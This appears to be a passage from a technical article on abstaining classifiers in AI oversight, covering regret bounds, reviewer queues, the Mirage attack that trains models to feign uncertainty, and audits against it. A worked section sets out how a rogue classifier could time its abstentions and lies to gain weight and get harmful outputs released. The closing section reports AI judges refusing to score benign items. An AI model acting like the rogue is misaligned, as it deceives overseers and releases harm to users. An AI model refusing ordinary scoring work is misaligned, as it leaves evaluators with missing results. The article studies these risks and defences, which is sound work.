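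Algorithms have gradually reached this lower bound. Goel and colleagues had already matched it, up to a logarithmic factor, for families of dimension 1, and had proved a similar result for rules shaped like rectangular boxes. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every family with a finite VC dimension, with total error growing roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Edelman and Goel reached about $T^{2/3}$ for rules that separate points in a plane by a straight line. Blanchard and colleagues then reduced the total to the order of $\sqrt{dT}$ for every family with finite VC dimension *d* and proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For *d* = 10 and a million rounds, $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 3,200, while $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000.

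Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm uses a version of the potential that counts the sets of past inputs for which the combiner could infer none of the labels from the rest of the record. The adversary can distort an estimated frequency by inserting many copies of one input, but it can't dilute a count this way. The company can also trade one error for the other, accepting on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ needless abstentions for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$. Nearly the same limits hold under censored feedback.

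These bounds match only in their growth rates. With constants included, the upper bound on mistakes in the balanced case is about 21,500 for *d* = 10 and a million rounds. For the lower bound, Yu and Blanchard prove only that, in dimension 1, some adversary can force an average of 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions.

The matching bounds also require an adversary that fixes its insertions in advance, but a hostile user can choose each request after seeing which earlier ones succeeded. Goel and colleagues' results for dimension 1 and for boxes cover such an adaptive adversary. Blanchard and colleagues' results do so only if the family also has finite "reduction dimension", which limits how many different subfamilies can remain after the combiner has learned a few labels.

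Linear rules meet this condition, and Blanchard and colleagues use direct aggregation to get the right growth in *T* for them, up to logarithmic factors. But for *p* features, the bound on needless abstentions is of order $p^5\, T^{1-\alpha} (\ln T)^5$. With nine features and a million rounds, $p^5 (\ln T)^5$ alone is about 30 billion, so the bound is too large to be useful at that scale. Nobody has yet shown whether a combiner can learn every family of finite VC dimension against an adaptive adversary without knowing the distribution.

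### Is abstaining ever free?

Blanchard and colleagues motivate the model with the example of a computer that guesses which branch of a program will run next. If it abstains, it waits for the program to reach that point, as it would have without guessing. Yu and Blanchard observe that in content moderation, an abstention may instead trigger a conservative default policy.

Suppose an adversary inserts 100,000 harmful outputs into a stream of a million, and the combiner abstains on every one. The combiner's error in this model is zero. If the company releases outputs the combiner abstains on by default, all 100,000 reach the adversary. If it escalates them for review at $2 each, as in the earlier example, it pays $200,000.

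If the company blocks unscored outputs, the adversary gains nothing, and the assumption that abstention is free is nearly right. It is less accurate for honest users with unusual requests, because the model treats every input from outside the ordinary distribution as an insertion and so may count blocking a harmless poem in Basque as free.

### What happens when reviewers are busy

Escalation lets an adversary affect other users as well, because everyone's outputs wait for the same reviewers. Suppose one chemist reviews the escalated chemistry answers at an average rate of 10 an hour, and 8 an hour arrive. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from arrival to verdict is

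$$\frac{1}{10-8} = 0.5 \text{ hours}.$$

If an adversary adds one answer an hour, the average delay rises to one hour. If it adds 1.5 an hour, the average delay rises to two hours, so 19% more work makes the delay four times as long as it was without the adversary. If it adds two or more an hour, the backlog grows without limit.

Suppose the adversary adds four escalated answers an hour and the company applies its default action to any answer that has waited too long. Twelve answers then arrive each hour and the chemist reviews ten, so in the long run one in six gets no review. If the queue treats everyone alike, a company that releases unreviewed answers lets a sixth of the adversary's material through unchecked, and one that blocks them withholds a sixth of ordinary users' escalated answers. Even harmless insertions use up the chemist's time. A limit on escalations per user would help,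 provided that the adversary can't easily open more accounts.

Social media companies already face this shortage of reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

A common practice is to escalate every post whose estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng point out that this overloads reviewers at busy times and leaves capacity unused at quiet ones. Their algorithm, BACID, sorts posts into types and estimates the expected loss from leaving each post unreviewed. It escalates a post only if a weighted version of that loss exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Reviewers then take the next post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how long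 each type takes to review.

Regret here is the average loss per period compared with a benchmark that has the same reviewers. Let ℓ be the longest time a post attracts views, and *K* the number of post types. Using only the AI, or sending every post to people, can lead to regret at least proportional to ℓ, while BACID's regret grows at most as $\sqrt{K\ell}$. With four types and a lifetime of 10,000 periods, these bounds are 10,000 for the first two methods and 200 for BACID, ignoring constants.

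Because posts are labeled only when reviewed, a rule based only on the benefit to the current post can yield too few labels. Lykouris and Weng's learning version keeps one extra place for a post whose label would be especially informative, and reviewers take that post first.

BACID's guarantee allows the mix of post types to change over time, so it covers sudden floods of posts. But it assumes that the distribution of harm within each type stays fixed and that reviewers always judge posts correctly. A hostile sender could change the distribution within a usually harmless type by making harmful posts resemble it.

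### Can the company detect hostile inputs instead?

The company could save its reviewers work by automatically rejecting inputs that someone has altered to fool the classifiers. But *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector of such inputs would imply a robust classifier, which researchers have found very hard to build.

Suppose a system gives the correct verdict on an original text. On every version with up to four changed words, it either gives that same verdict or abstains. Tramèr's construction turns it into a classifier that never abstains and is correct on every version with up to two changed words:

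1. Run the system on the altered text. If it gives a verdict, use it.
2. If it abstains, search all texts within two word changes of the altered one until the system gives a verdict on one of them, and use that.

The search always succeeds, because the original text is among the candidates. Every candidate is also within four changes of the original, so any verdict the system gives is correct. The same argument works for any measure of distance. It resembles a result about error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier withstanding two changes can be turned into a detector withstanding four.

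Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors of altered images. The results reported for 12 of them would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, a detector 90% robust to changes of a certain size on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, would imply a classifier 90% robust to changes half that size. The best known classifier was about 79% robust to those smaller changes. Later tests completely broke many of the 12 detectors.

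The construction is far too slow to use, because a text of 500 words with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 3 × 10¹⁴ versions with exactly two changed words. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that a fast detector is easier to build than a fast classifier. Tramèr doubts that this helps much, because the evidence suggests that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data.

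Tramèr's definition also lets the system abstain on altered inputs without penalty, so the difficulty doesn't come from penalties for abstaining. The injection model gives stronger results because it assumes a family of limited complexity that contains a perfect rule, and because the combiner learns from its mistakes. A company shouldn't expect the same results from a fixed classifier just because it can abstain.

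### Senders who adapt to the rule

Some senders want a favourable verdict rather than an abstention, and the possibility of an abstention makes that verdict harder to get. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, study a company that announces its classifier and its abstention rule. Applicants then decide whether to disguise themselves. An applicant gains 1 from a favourable verdict and nothing from an abstention, and loses more the bigger the disguise.

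If the company chooses its abstention rule optimally, the option to abstain never increases its expected loss, since it could choose never to abstain. The effect on the amount of disguise is less simple. In the paper's main example, applicants' true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above 0 are qualified. Disguise is worthwhile only if it raises the score by at most *K*.

With *K* = 1 and no abstention, every unqualified applicant with a score above −1 moves up to 0 and passes. These are a quarter of all applicants, so the company's expected loss is 0.25. If each abstention adds 0.2 to the loss, the company minimizes its expected loss by abstaining on scores between −1 and 1. Unqualified applicants would then have to reach 1 to pass, and they would lose more than they gained by doing so, so none try. The expected loss falls to 0.05, although qualified applicants with scores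 below 1 now have to exaggerate to pass.

When disguise is easier, abstention can increase it. With *K* = 3.5, the company abstains on everything between −2 and 2, so applicants must reach 2. A quarter of the unqualified applicants give up, but the others disguise themselves much more. Averaged over all applicants, disguise by unqualified ones rises from 0.5 to about 1.03. The company's loss still falls, from 0.5 to 0.4. In general, abstention reduces disguise by unqualified applicants when *K* is at most 2, can reduce or increase it when *K* is between 2 and 4, and never reduces it when *K* is above 4.

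The example has a single feature and a fixed classifier, and the company knows exactly how hard disguise is. It also assumes that abstention is worthless to the applicant, which in oversight corresponds to blocking unscored outputs. Alkarmi and colleagues don't consider a company that releases them. With the example's values, *K* = 1 and abstention between −1 and 1, an applicant to such a company would pass with any score above −1. Every unqualified applicant either has such a score already or can reach one, so all of them would get through, compared with half when the company never abstains and none when it blocks. If the company escalates instead, an unqualified applicant in the abstention range gets through when the reviewer makes a mistake or when the company releases whatever it can't review in time.

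## Can the operator or a classifier itself misuse abstention?

The people who run a classifier can also benefit from its abstentions, and a classifier with its own aims could too, at least in theory. An abstention looks like caution, so it raises less suspicion than a wrong verdict.

### A model trained to look unsure

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. When the lender's model is unsure about an applicant, the case goes to a slow and demanding review. If the lender can make the model unsure about the applicants it wants to turn away, many of them will give up, and a regulator will see few rejections.

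Rabanser and colleagues prove that this is possible in principle. For any ordinary feed-forward neural network, someone can construct a second one that gives the same outputs everywhere except in a chosen region of inputs, where its raw scores shift by chosen amounts. That construction is cumbersome, so they also tested Mirage, a training method that lowers the model's confidence inside the region while keeping the correct answer slightly ahead of the others. In the loan experiment, they aimed for a probability of about 60% for the correct answer. The model then abstains on most of the region, but the lender can still see which answer it scores highest.

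The table gives results for four of the five datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy.

| Target of the attack | Share of data | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of willows | 1.0% | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 |
| White male faces | 22.9% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 |
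| Home-improvement loans for under-35s with low credit scores | 2.2% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 |

Accuracy inside the targeted regions hardly changed either. For the loan applicants it went from 93.6% to 93.7%, so an audit that checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

### Auditing the confidence

The attack does leave a trace, because a model that claims 60% confidence and is right 94% of the time is badly calibrated. Confidential Guardian, the remedy that Rabanser and colleagues propose, looks for such gaps without making the institution reveal its model:

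1. The auditor supplies reference examples with known labels.
2. The institution commits to one model cryptographically, so it can't substitute another during the audit.
3. It runs that model on the examples and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the scores are genuine. Such a proof convinces the auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
4. The protocol groups the answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.
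5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is within a set tolerance.

In the group that Mirage targeted, the gap was 0.58 for the willows and 0.11 for the loans. The loan figure is probably smaller because that group also included applicants for whom the model's low confidence was justified.

Choosing the tolerance takes some judgment. Rabanser and colleagues suggest allowing an average gap of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03, but their two image models already had gaps of about 0.07 before the attack. Miscalibration also has innocent causes, so they treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate.

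The proofs are quick to compute only for small models. At 0.42 seconds per example, auditing the loan model on 9,000 examples takes about an hour on a laptop. The face model would take an estimated 333 seconds per example, or 18 days for its 4,741 examples. Many oversight classifiers are language models with billions of parameters, far larger than either of these models.

### What the audit can miss

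The reference examples must include the targeted region. Mirage became much harder to detect as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of that region from the reference set. This would be a serious problem for rare harms. If a topic makes up one in 20,000 outputs, a random reference set of 10,000 will contain 0.5 examples of it on average, so the auditor has to collect such examples deliberately.

A milder attack is also harder to detect. Under the mildest attack on willow images, the average calibration error was 0.068, compared with 0.066 without an attack. But the model's confidence on willows overlapped more with its confidence on other images than under stronger attacks, which makes it harder for the institution to abstain on willows alone.

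Some abuses would probably pass the audit. An institution could withhold training data for a region, so that its model performs poorly there and reports low confidence. That model could be perfectly calibrated, and only an accuracy check on the region would expose the abuse. The institution could also declare a topic outside the model's competence and never ask for a score.

Rabanser and colleagues tested small image and tabular models, so applying their results to oversight is an inference. If a company blocks or escalates outputs when its classifier abstains, it could use a Mirage-like classifier to withhold or delay answers on a topic it dislikes, such as criticism of the company. If it releases those outputs, it could use the classifier to let through a kind of output that is profitable but harmful. In both cases, its records would show abstentions rather than wrong verdicts.

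### A classifier that picks its moments

Now suppose the company is honest but one of its classifiers acts to get certain harmful outputs released. The developer may have built this rogue classifier that way, someone may have tampered with its training, or it may be a language model that has acquired goals of its own.

A rogue classifier usually can't get a harmful output approved by abstaining on it. If an honest classifier scores the output 0.90, the verdict is 0.90. The rogue classifier has to call the output harmless while it holds most of the weight, and abstention helps it keep that weight.

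Suppose a rogue and an honest classifier start with equal weights under SBayes. On 50 easy outputs, the rogue gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the honest classifier gives it 0.90. The ratio of their weights becomes

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^{50} = 1.1^{50} \approx 117,$$

which gives the rogue about 99.2% of the weight. Then a harmful output arrives. The rogue scores it 0.01 and the honest classifier scores it 0.90, so the verdict is

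$$0.992 \times 0.01 + 0.008 \times 0.90 \approx 0.018.$$

The company releases the output, and the theorem still holds. Over all 51 outputs, the combiner's log loss is 5.23 and the honest classifier's is 5.37, so the regret against the honest classifier is −0.14. The SBayes bound allows regret of up to ln 2, or 0.69. The combiner's loss is 4.08 lower than the honest classifier's on the easy outputs and only 3.94 higher on the harmful one.

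Once a reviewer labels the output as harmful, the rogue classifier's share falls to 57%. If it continues to give false ratings, the second harmful output gets a verdict of 0.40 and the third gets 0.89. With a cutoff of 0.5, the company releases the first two harmful outputs and catches the third.

A longer run of easy outputs makes this much worse. Each revealed lie divides the rogue's weight relative to the honest classifier's by 90, and about 47 easy outputs undo that loss. After 1,000 easy outputs, the rogue could get 22 harmful ones released in a row. The earlier stream of a million outputs has 50 harmful ones, or about 20,000 harmless outputs for each, so the rogue could probably lie about all 50.

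So far the rogue has answered every time. Suppose the stream also contains 14 hard outputs, on which the rogue could assign the correct label a probability of only 0.5, while the honest classifier assigns it 0.7. If the rogue answered them all, its share would fall from 99% to 51%, but if it abstains on them, its share stays at 99%.

The example favors the rogue because the honest classifier is too cautious on easy outputs. If the honest classifier gave the correct label 0.98 instead of 0.90, the rogue would hold only 62% of the weight after 50 easy outputs, and the verdict on the harmful one would be 0.34. The rogue would need about 470 easy outputs to reach 99% of the weight, which is a real obstacle in a short stream but a small one in a stream of a million outputs.

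### What is known about malicious experts

*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) proves a related result for two experts who never abstain. One is honest and is right with probability μ. The other knows every correct label in advance and chooses whether to lie to maximize the combiner's total loss. The combiner multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed factor each time that expert is wrong.

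A malicious expert that has to plan all its lies beforehand can't, in the long run, push the combiner's average loss above 1 − μ, the honest expert's error rate. If it can react to events, it can exceed that rate, for example by lying when its weight is one half and then telling the truth until the honest expert's next error restores the lost weight. With μ = 0.9 and a penalty that halves the weight, this strategy raises the average loss from 0.10 to 0.115. No strategy can raise it above 1 − μ², which is 0.19 here. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that an adaptive version of the algorithm is asymptotically optimal against such an expert.

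That protects the average loss, but the rogue in the example needs only a few well-timed lies, which barely affect the average. The rogue is hypothetical, though. Bayraktar and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised expert, and Mirage shows only that an owner can train a model to be unsure on command. Neither is evidence that an AI classifier has ever timed its own abstentions to gain influence. To do so, a classifier would have to recognise which outputs it is likely to misjudge, which companies already want from a classifier that abstains. It would also have to keep the same aim across many separate outputs and identify the harmful ones it is meant to let through.

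### Charging for abstention

An obvious remedy is for the company to penalize abstention by multiplying a classifier's weight by $e^{-s}$ whenever it abstains, where *s* is the size of the penalty. This weakens SBayes's guarantee, so the combiner's excess loss over a classifier's awake rounds is at most ln *N* plus *s* times the number of rounds on which that classifier abstained.

The charge most affects honest specialists. The chemistry classifier in the running case abstains on 800 of every 1,000 outputs. At *s* = 0.01, those abstentions would divide its weight by about 3,000, while the rogue's 14 abstentions would reduce its weight by only 13% before rescaling. To cancel the rogue's advantage from skipping the hard outputs, *s* would have to be about 0.34.

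The company could penalize only abstentions within a classifier's declared field, but something other than the classifier would then have to decide which outputs belong to that field. Even then, the penalty would push an honest chemistry classifier to guess about the ambiguous paragraph on pool chemicals.

Freund and Hsu (2008) describe a gentler version in *A new Hedging algorithm and its application to inferring latent random variables*. Their algorithm shrinks every expert's past gains by a small fraction α in each round, so the gains of an expert that keeps abstaining decay toward zero. At α = 0.001, the expert still has about 37% of its gains after abstaining for 1,000 rounds.

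Discounting would stop the rogue from relying on an old record, but easy outputs keep adding to its recent one. Suppose the company applied a steep discount of α = 0.05 to the logarithm of the weight ratio in SBayes, so that anything more than a few dozen outputs old had little effect on the weights. A steady supply of easy outputs would still give the rogue 87% of the weight, and the verdict on the harmful output would be about 0.13.

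### Limits on weight

A company could also guarantee every classifier a minimum share of the weight. With two classifiers, a 5% floor for one is a 95% cap for the other. The floor barely helps with the first lie, raising the verdict only from 0.018 to 0.055, but it greatly speeds up recovery. After one revealed lie, the honest classifier holds 83% of the weight and the next harmful output gets a verdict of 0.74. Without the floor, the same recovery took 22 lies after 1,000 easy outputs.

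To catch the first lie at a cutoff of 0.5, the company would have to cap the rogue at about 45% of the weight. It can cap every classifier this way only if at least three are awake, and the cap fails if two of them are copies of the same rogue. The cap would also prevent a good specialist from outvoting two classifiers that know less. If the code classifier scores a malicious script 0.9 and two others score it 0.1, a 40% cap keeps the verdict at or below 0.42.

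Both limits weaken the regret bound. With a 5% floor and two classifiers, the combiner can lose up to 0.051 more per output than the better classifier, and the total excess keeps growing with the number of outputs. A company worried about rare, severe harms might reasonably accept this extra loss.

### Rewarding honest scores

Other researchers have tried to remove the incentive to misreport. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, assume that each expert has a private belief and reports whatever maximizes its expected weight. As evidence that people misreport, they cite public weather forecasters who have reported a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike being surprised by rain.

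Whether an expert does best by reporting its true belief depends on the loss function. Suppose an expert believes that an output is harmful with probability *b* and reports *p*. Under absolute loss, its expected loss is *b*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *b*)*p*, which is linear in *p*, so the best report is always 0 or 1. For example, an expert with *b* = 0.49 should report 0. Under square loss, the expected loss is lowest at *p* = *b*, and the standard algorithms make honest reporting the expert's best strategy. For absolute loss, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild conditions, no algorithm's average regret against the experts' true beliefs can shrink to zero.

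Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, point out that an expert's influence depends on its share of the total weight, which changes its incentives even under square loss. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and two of three experts report a 0 probability of harm. The third believes the probability is 0.5, but it maximizes its expected share by reporting about 0.53. If the output turns out to be harmful, the other two lose half their weight, so any weight the third keeps is a larger share of the total.

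Their remedy, Weighted-Score Update, changes each share in proportion to how far the expert's loss is from the weighted average loss:

$$p_{t+1,i} = p_{t,i}\left(1 - \eta\Big(\ell_{t,i} - \sum_j p_{t,j}\,\ell_{t,j}\Big)\right).$$

An expert's new share is a linear function of its loss, so it maximizes its expected share by minimizing its expected loss. Under square loss, it does this by reporting its true belief. The regret is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln N}$, or about 3,460 for 20 experts and a million rounds. When the method and a standard multiplicative algorithm were run on the same forecasts from a football prediction contest, their regret was almost identical.

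This guarantee covers experts who care only about their share in the next round. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) extends it to experts who care about any future round. For every past round, the algorithm picks one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its loss. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. The regret grows as $\sqrt{TN}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof that experts report honestly assumes each expert believes that the labels and the other experts' reports are independent across rounds.

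In all three models, every expert the algorithm asks must give a report. If a company let classifiers abstain under Weighted-Score Update and left their shares unchanged when they did, a classifier seeking influence would answer only when it expected to beat the average of the others. This is sensible behaviour for an honest specialist, but the rogue also uses it to keep its record clean.

The larger difficulty is that these methods reward honesty with influence, and the rogue uses influence only to get a harmful output released. It already reports accurately on the easy outputs. With η = 0.5 and square loss, Weighted-Score Update would require the rogue to report on about 960 easy outputs, instead of 50, to gain 99% of the weight. But the update also reacts more slowly to lies. Once the rogue had 99% of the weight, it could get 12 harmful outputs past a cutoff of 0.5, compared with two under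 SBayes. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention work by Boutilier on experts who have a stake in the action taken, which is closer to the rogue's situation, but their own guarantees don't cover such experts.

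## How can abstention hide failures, and how can they be measured?

Abstention can mislead a company even when nobody is abusing it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. A classifier abstains on 1,000 outputs, which include 60 of the harmful ones. It catches 38 of the other 40, and the company reports a recall of 95%. The share of all 100 harmful outputs that it actually stops depends on its default action:

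| What happens to the 1,000 unscored outputs | Harmful outputs stopped | Recall over the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases them | 38 | 38% |
| Reviewers catch half of the harmful ones | 68 | 68% |
| Reviewers catch all of the harmful ones | 98 | 98% |
| The company blocks them | 98 | 98% |

Blocking does as well as perfect review, but it also withholds 940 harmless outputs.

If the classifier had abstained at random, the 1,000 unscored outputs would have included about 10 harmful ones, and the 95% figure would be a fair estimate of its performance on them. Instead, 6% of the unscored outputs are harmful, compared with 0.44% of the scored ones. Such a difference is likely in practice, because classifiers tend to abstain on unfamiliar, ambiguous or dangerous outputs, and hostile users can produce these on purpose.

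### Estimating the missing verdicts

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats abstentions as missing data. The evaluator has a test set with correct labels but sees the classifier's verdict only when it answers, as might happen with a classifier bought from a vendor. The evaluator tries to estimate the "counterfactual score", the average score the classifier would have had if it had been forced to answer every time.

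This is possible under two conditions. First, verdicts must be "missing at random", meaning that for any given input, the decision to abstain carries no further information about whether the verdict would have been right. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds if the test data are independent of the training data, because the classifier then has no access to the correct label. It could fail if the test data come from a public benchmark that the vendor used for training. The second condition, "positivity", requires the classifier to have at least a small chance of answering every input.

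The evaluator then fits two models. One predicts how well the classifier will score on a given input, and the evaluator fits it only to the inputs that received an answer. The other predicts how likely the classifier is to abstain. The "doubly robust" estimate starts with the first model's prediction for every input and corrects it with the results that the evaluator did see, using inverse-probability weighting:

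$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(x_i) + \frac{1-r_i}{1-\hat\pi(x_i)}\,\bigl(s_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $s_i$ is the classifier's score on input $x_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), $r_i$ is 1 if it abstained and 0 if it answered, $\hat\mu$ is the predicted score, and $\hat\pi$ is the predicted probability of abstaining.

An example from Choe and colleagues shows how the correction works when the inputs are 50 letters and 50 scripts. A classifier judges every letter correctly. It abstains on 80% of the scripts at random, answers the other 10, and gets 8 of them right. Its accuracy on answered inputs is 58 out of 60, or 96.7%. Suppose the evaluator's first model crudely predicts this accuracy for every input, giving an initial estimate of 96.7 correct verdicts out of 100. The model predicts 9.67 correct verdicts on the 10 answered scripts, 1.67 more than the classifier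 got. Each answered script represents five scripts, so the estimate falls by 8.33. The model also predicts 48.33 correct verdicts on the letters, where the classifier got all 50, so the estimate rises by 1.67. The corrected estimate is 90 out of 100, which is exactly right if the classifier would also have got 80% of the other scripts right.

The first model was wrong here, but the method needs only one good model, and the second was right. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias is roughly the product of their errors, so they still need to be reasonably good. In a simulation with two-dimensional inputs, the method's 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference between two classifiers 5% of the time, as intended, when the evaluator used flexible models, but every time when the evaluator used simple linear ones. Predicting where a classifier will abstain is presumably harder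 for text than for two-dimensional inputs.

Positivity is the larger obstacle. If a classifier always abstains on a given kind of input, the evaluator has no results for that kind of input, and the correction formula divides by zero. In the opening case, the classifier might have caught all or none of the 60 harmful outputs it skipped, so its recall without abstention could be anywhere from 38% to 98%. No statistical method can narrow that range without further assumptions. Many real abstention rules violate positivity. A fixed confidence threshold produces the same decision every time for a given input, and a chemistry classifier may be designed never to score code.

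Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors require vendors to supply classifiers that have an agreed minimum chance of answering. With a 5% minimum, the evaluator in the opening case would see about 50 verdicts on the 1,000 skipped outputs, but only about three of those would be on harmful outputs. A company that runs its own classifier can more simply record the score even when the classifier abstains.

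The counterfactual score describes only the classifier, not the whole oversight system, so it can't replace the recall figures in the table. It matters most if the company may have to rely on the withheld verdicts, for example when reviewers are overloaded. An older measure, from Condessa and colleagues, counts an abstention as a success if the withheld verdict would have been wrong. If the classifier in the example were right on only 60% of scripts instead of 80%, its counterfactual score would fall from 90% to 80%, but its score on the older measure would rise from 66% to 72%. That increase makes sense only if a competent reviewer takes over each skipped case.

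### Risk–coverage curves

Researchers more often report selective risk at a fixed coverage, such as the error rate on the 70% of outputs the classifier is most confident about. In the opening case, if there were no false alarms, the classifier made 2 errors on 9,000 scored outputs, a selective risk of 0.02% at 90% coverage. This figure accurately describes the scored outputs, but it leaves out 60 of the 100 harmful ones.

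A risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage, from the single most confident verdict to the whole test set. The curve depends only on how the classifier's confidence ranks the outputs, so better calibration alone can't fix errors in the ranking, as Rabanser (2025) argues in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. Researchers usually compare methods by the area under the curve, where smaller is better.

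*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Suppose one classifier makes a single error in 100 verdicts, on the verdict it was most confident about, and another makes seven, ranked 50th to 56th in confidence. Their areas are about 0.052 and 0.046, so the classifier with seven errors looks better. The first classifier's selective risk is 100% at the left end of the curve, 50% after two verdicts and 33% after three, and these high early values outweigh the 99 correct verdicts that follow the error.

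Traub and colleagues correct this by dividing the number of errors on accepted outputs by the number of all outputs, instead of by the number accepted. They call this "generalized risk", and the area under its curve is the average rate of undetected errors across all thresholds. For the two classifiers above, the new areas are 0.010 and 0.034, so the one with a single error scores better. When they compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six datasets, the new measure changed the top three on five of them.

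Oversight should arguably penalize confident errors heavily, since the classifier never escalates them. The new measure still penalizes them most, because an error at the top of the ranking counts at every threshold. In a real example from Traub and colleagues, many of the confident "errors" that drove the old measure were ambiguous or mislabelled images, which are a poor basis for choosing a classifier.

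But generalized risk doesn't solve the problem in the opening case, because an error on an output that the classifier declined to score counts as zero, as if a reviewer always caught it. The generalized risk is 2 in 10,000, or 0.02%. If the company releases unscored outputs, 62 harmful outputs reach users, or 0.62%. A company that releases unscored outputs has to count the harmful ones as errors.

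Error rates are also a weak measure when harms are rare. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy alone is often an inadequate measure when one class is much larger than the other. Both areas allow other loss functions, so a company could give misses more weight than false alarms.

### Who bears the errors

Abstention can raise average accuracy and still leave some groups worse off. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which an irrelevant attribute is correlated with the correct label. One dataset contains online comments labelled for toxicity, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions Christianity. The researchers divided each dataset into groups by label and attribute, then let ordinary models abstain on more and more examples.

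Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped the group with the lowest initial accuracy less or not at all. On a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of the examples raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On the toxicity data, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

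Abstention can lower accuracy on some inputs because a model that relies on a shortcut tends to be confidently wrong where the shortcut fails. Suppose a code classifier has learned to associate malicious scripts with comments in English. Of 100 malicious scripts with comments in Basque, it flags 40, 30 of them with low confidence, and misses 60, 20 of them with low confidence. If it abstains whenever its confidence is low, it keeps 10 correct verdicts and 40 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls from 40% on all 100 scripts to 20% on the 50 it still judges.

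Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate on all of them. This requires knowing the groups during training, and a company may not know them. The company can at least report coverage and recall separately for each kind of output it can identify.

Unequal abstention may also be unlawful when the decisions concern people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways of handling an uncertain prediction and how UK law applies to them, using loans and reoffending risk as case studies. "Selective abstention" withholds the prediction from the human decision-maker, while "selective friction" shows it with a warning that it is uncertain.

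Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage can be indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Models are often less certain about groups that are rare in their training data. Withholding uncertain predictions therefore sends more people from those groups into a separate process, where waits are longer and decisions vary more between loan officers. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this disadvantage is hard to justify when showing the prediction with a warning would be less restrictive.

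They are more cautious about whether the warning leads to better decisions. A loan officer might defer to the model anyway, or might treat the warning as a reason to refuse an applicant the model had rated low-risk. They cite evidence that most overrides by lenders are either no better than random or favour already advantaged groups.

Their argument doesn't transfer directly to screening an AI system's outputs, but showing reviewers the uncertain score would have a practical benefit there. If the company also records the score with each reviewer's decision, the classifier's verdict is no longer missing, and the company can measure how good the classifier is on the cases it escalates. Reviewers who label cases for that measurement should probably decide before they see the score, since it might sway them.

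### When the judge gives no usable verdict

Evaluations that use a language model as the judge can lose verdicts without anyone noticing. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used an AI judge to score a Brazilian language model on a set of questions that included six about safety. The judge refused to score any response to two of the six. Its provider returns a refusal as a normal response, not an error, so the two items disappeared from the average. Eight earlier reports from the same project had the same gap. A model that handled all four remaining items safely would score 100%, although its true score could be as low as 67%.

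In an early experiment for *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked, even though the instructions made clear that the model was acting as a judge.

Refusals also occur on material that isn't obviously dangerous. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks and counted refusals separately from malformed answers. When asked to choose the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19, a Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of the time and gave a malformed answer another 22.4% of the time, so it gave no usable verdict nearly half the time. A Claude Opus model refused 5.1% of the time, and almost all the other judges never refused. A company that compared judges only on the verdicts they gave would be comparing them on different sets of questions.

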